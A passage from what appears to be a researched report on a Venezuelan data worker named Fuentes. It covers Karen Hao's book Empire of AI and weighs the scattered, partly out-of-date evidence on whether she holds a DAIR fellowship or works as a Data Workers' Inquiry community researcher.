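Hao wrote about Venezuelan data workers again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela the Hidden Workforce Behind Oil AI and a Fragile Nation* describes the book's account of Venezuelans who tag images and moderate content for little money, and a Daily Maverick article on the book (2025) also mentions Venezuela. Hao had met Fuentes in Colombia and built much of the 2022 article around her, so the book very probably tells her story, though this too is unconfirmed.

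### Her role at DAIR

There is no confirmation that Fuentes holds a DAIR fellowship, so this report can't give a title, start date or duties. A fellowship is plausible because DAIR does appoint workers as fellows. DAIR's *Krystal Kauffman* lists Kauffman as a research fellow, and Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, has held the same position.

DAIR's staff page had no entry for Fuentes in November 2025. This is weak evidence, partly because the page was out of date and still listed Kauffman as the lead organiser of Turkopticon, a post she has since left. The page also cannot show whether Fuentes was appointed in 2026.

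In May 2026, the Data Workers' Inquiry's team page, *The Team*, listed Fuentes as a community researcher. It mentioned Kauffman's fellowship and another community researcher's past work for DAIR, but no DAIR position for Fuentes. However, her entry repeated her 2024 biography word for word, so it may be out of date.

Her documented connection to DAIR is therefore her work as a community researcher on a project that the institute co-runs and helps fund. The biography describes her as still working on various platforms, but the latest dated evidence is from October 2025, when she told Rojas she was working for five of them.
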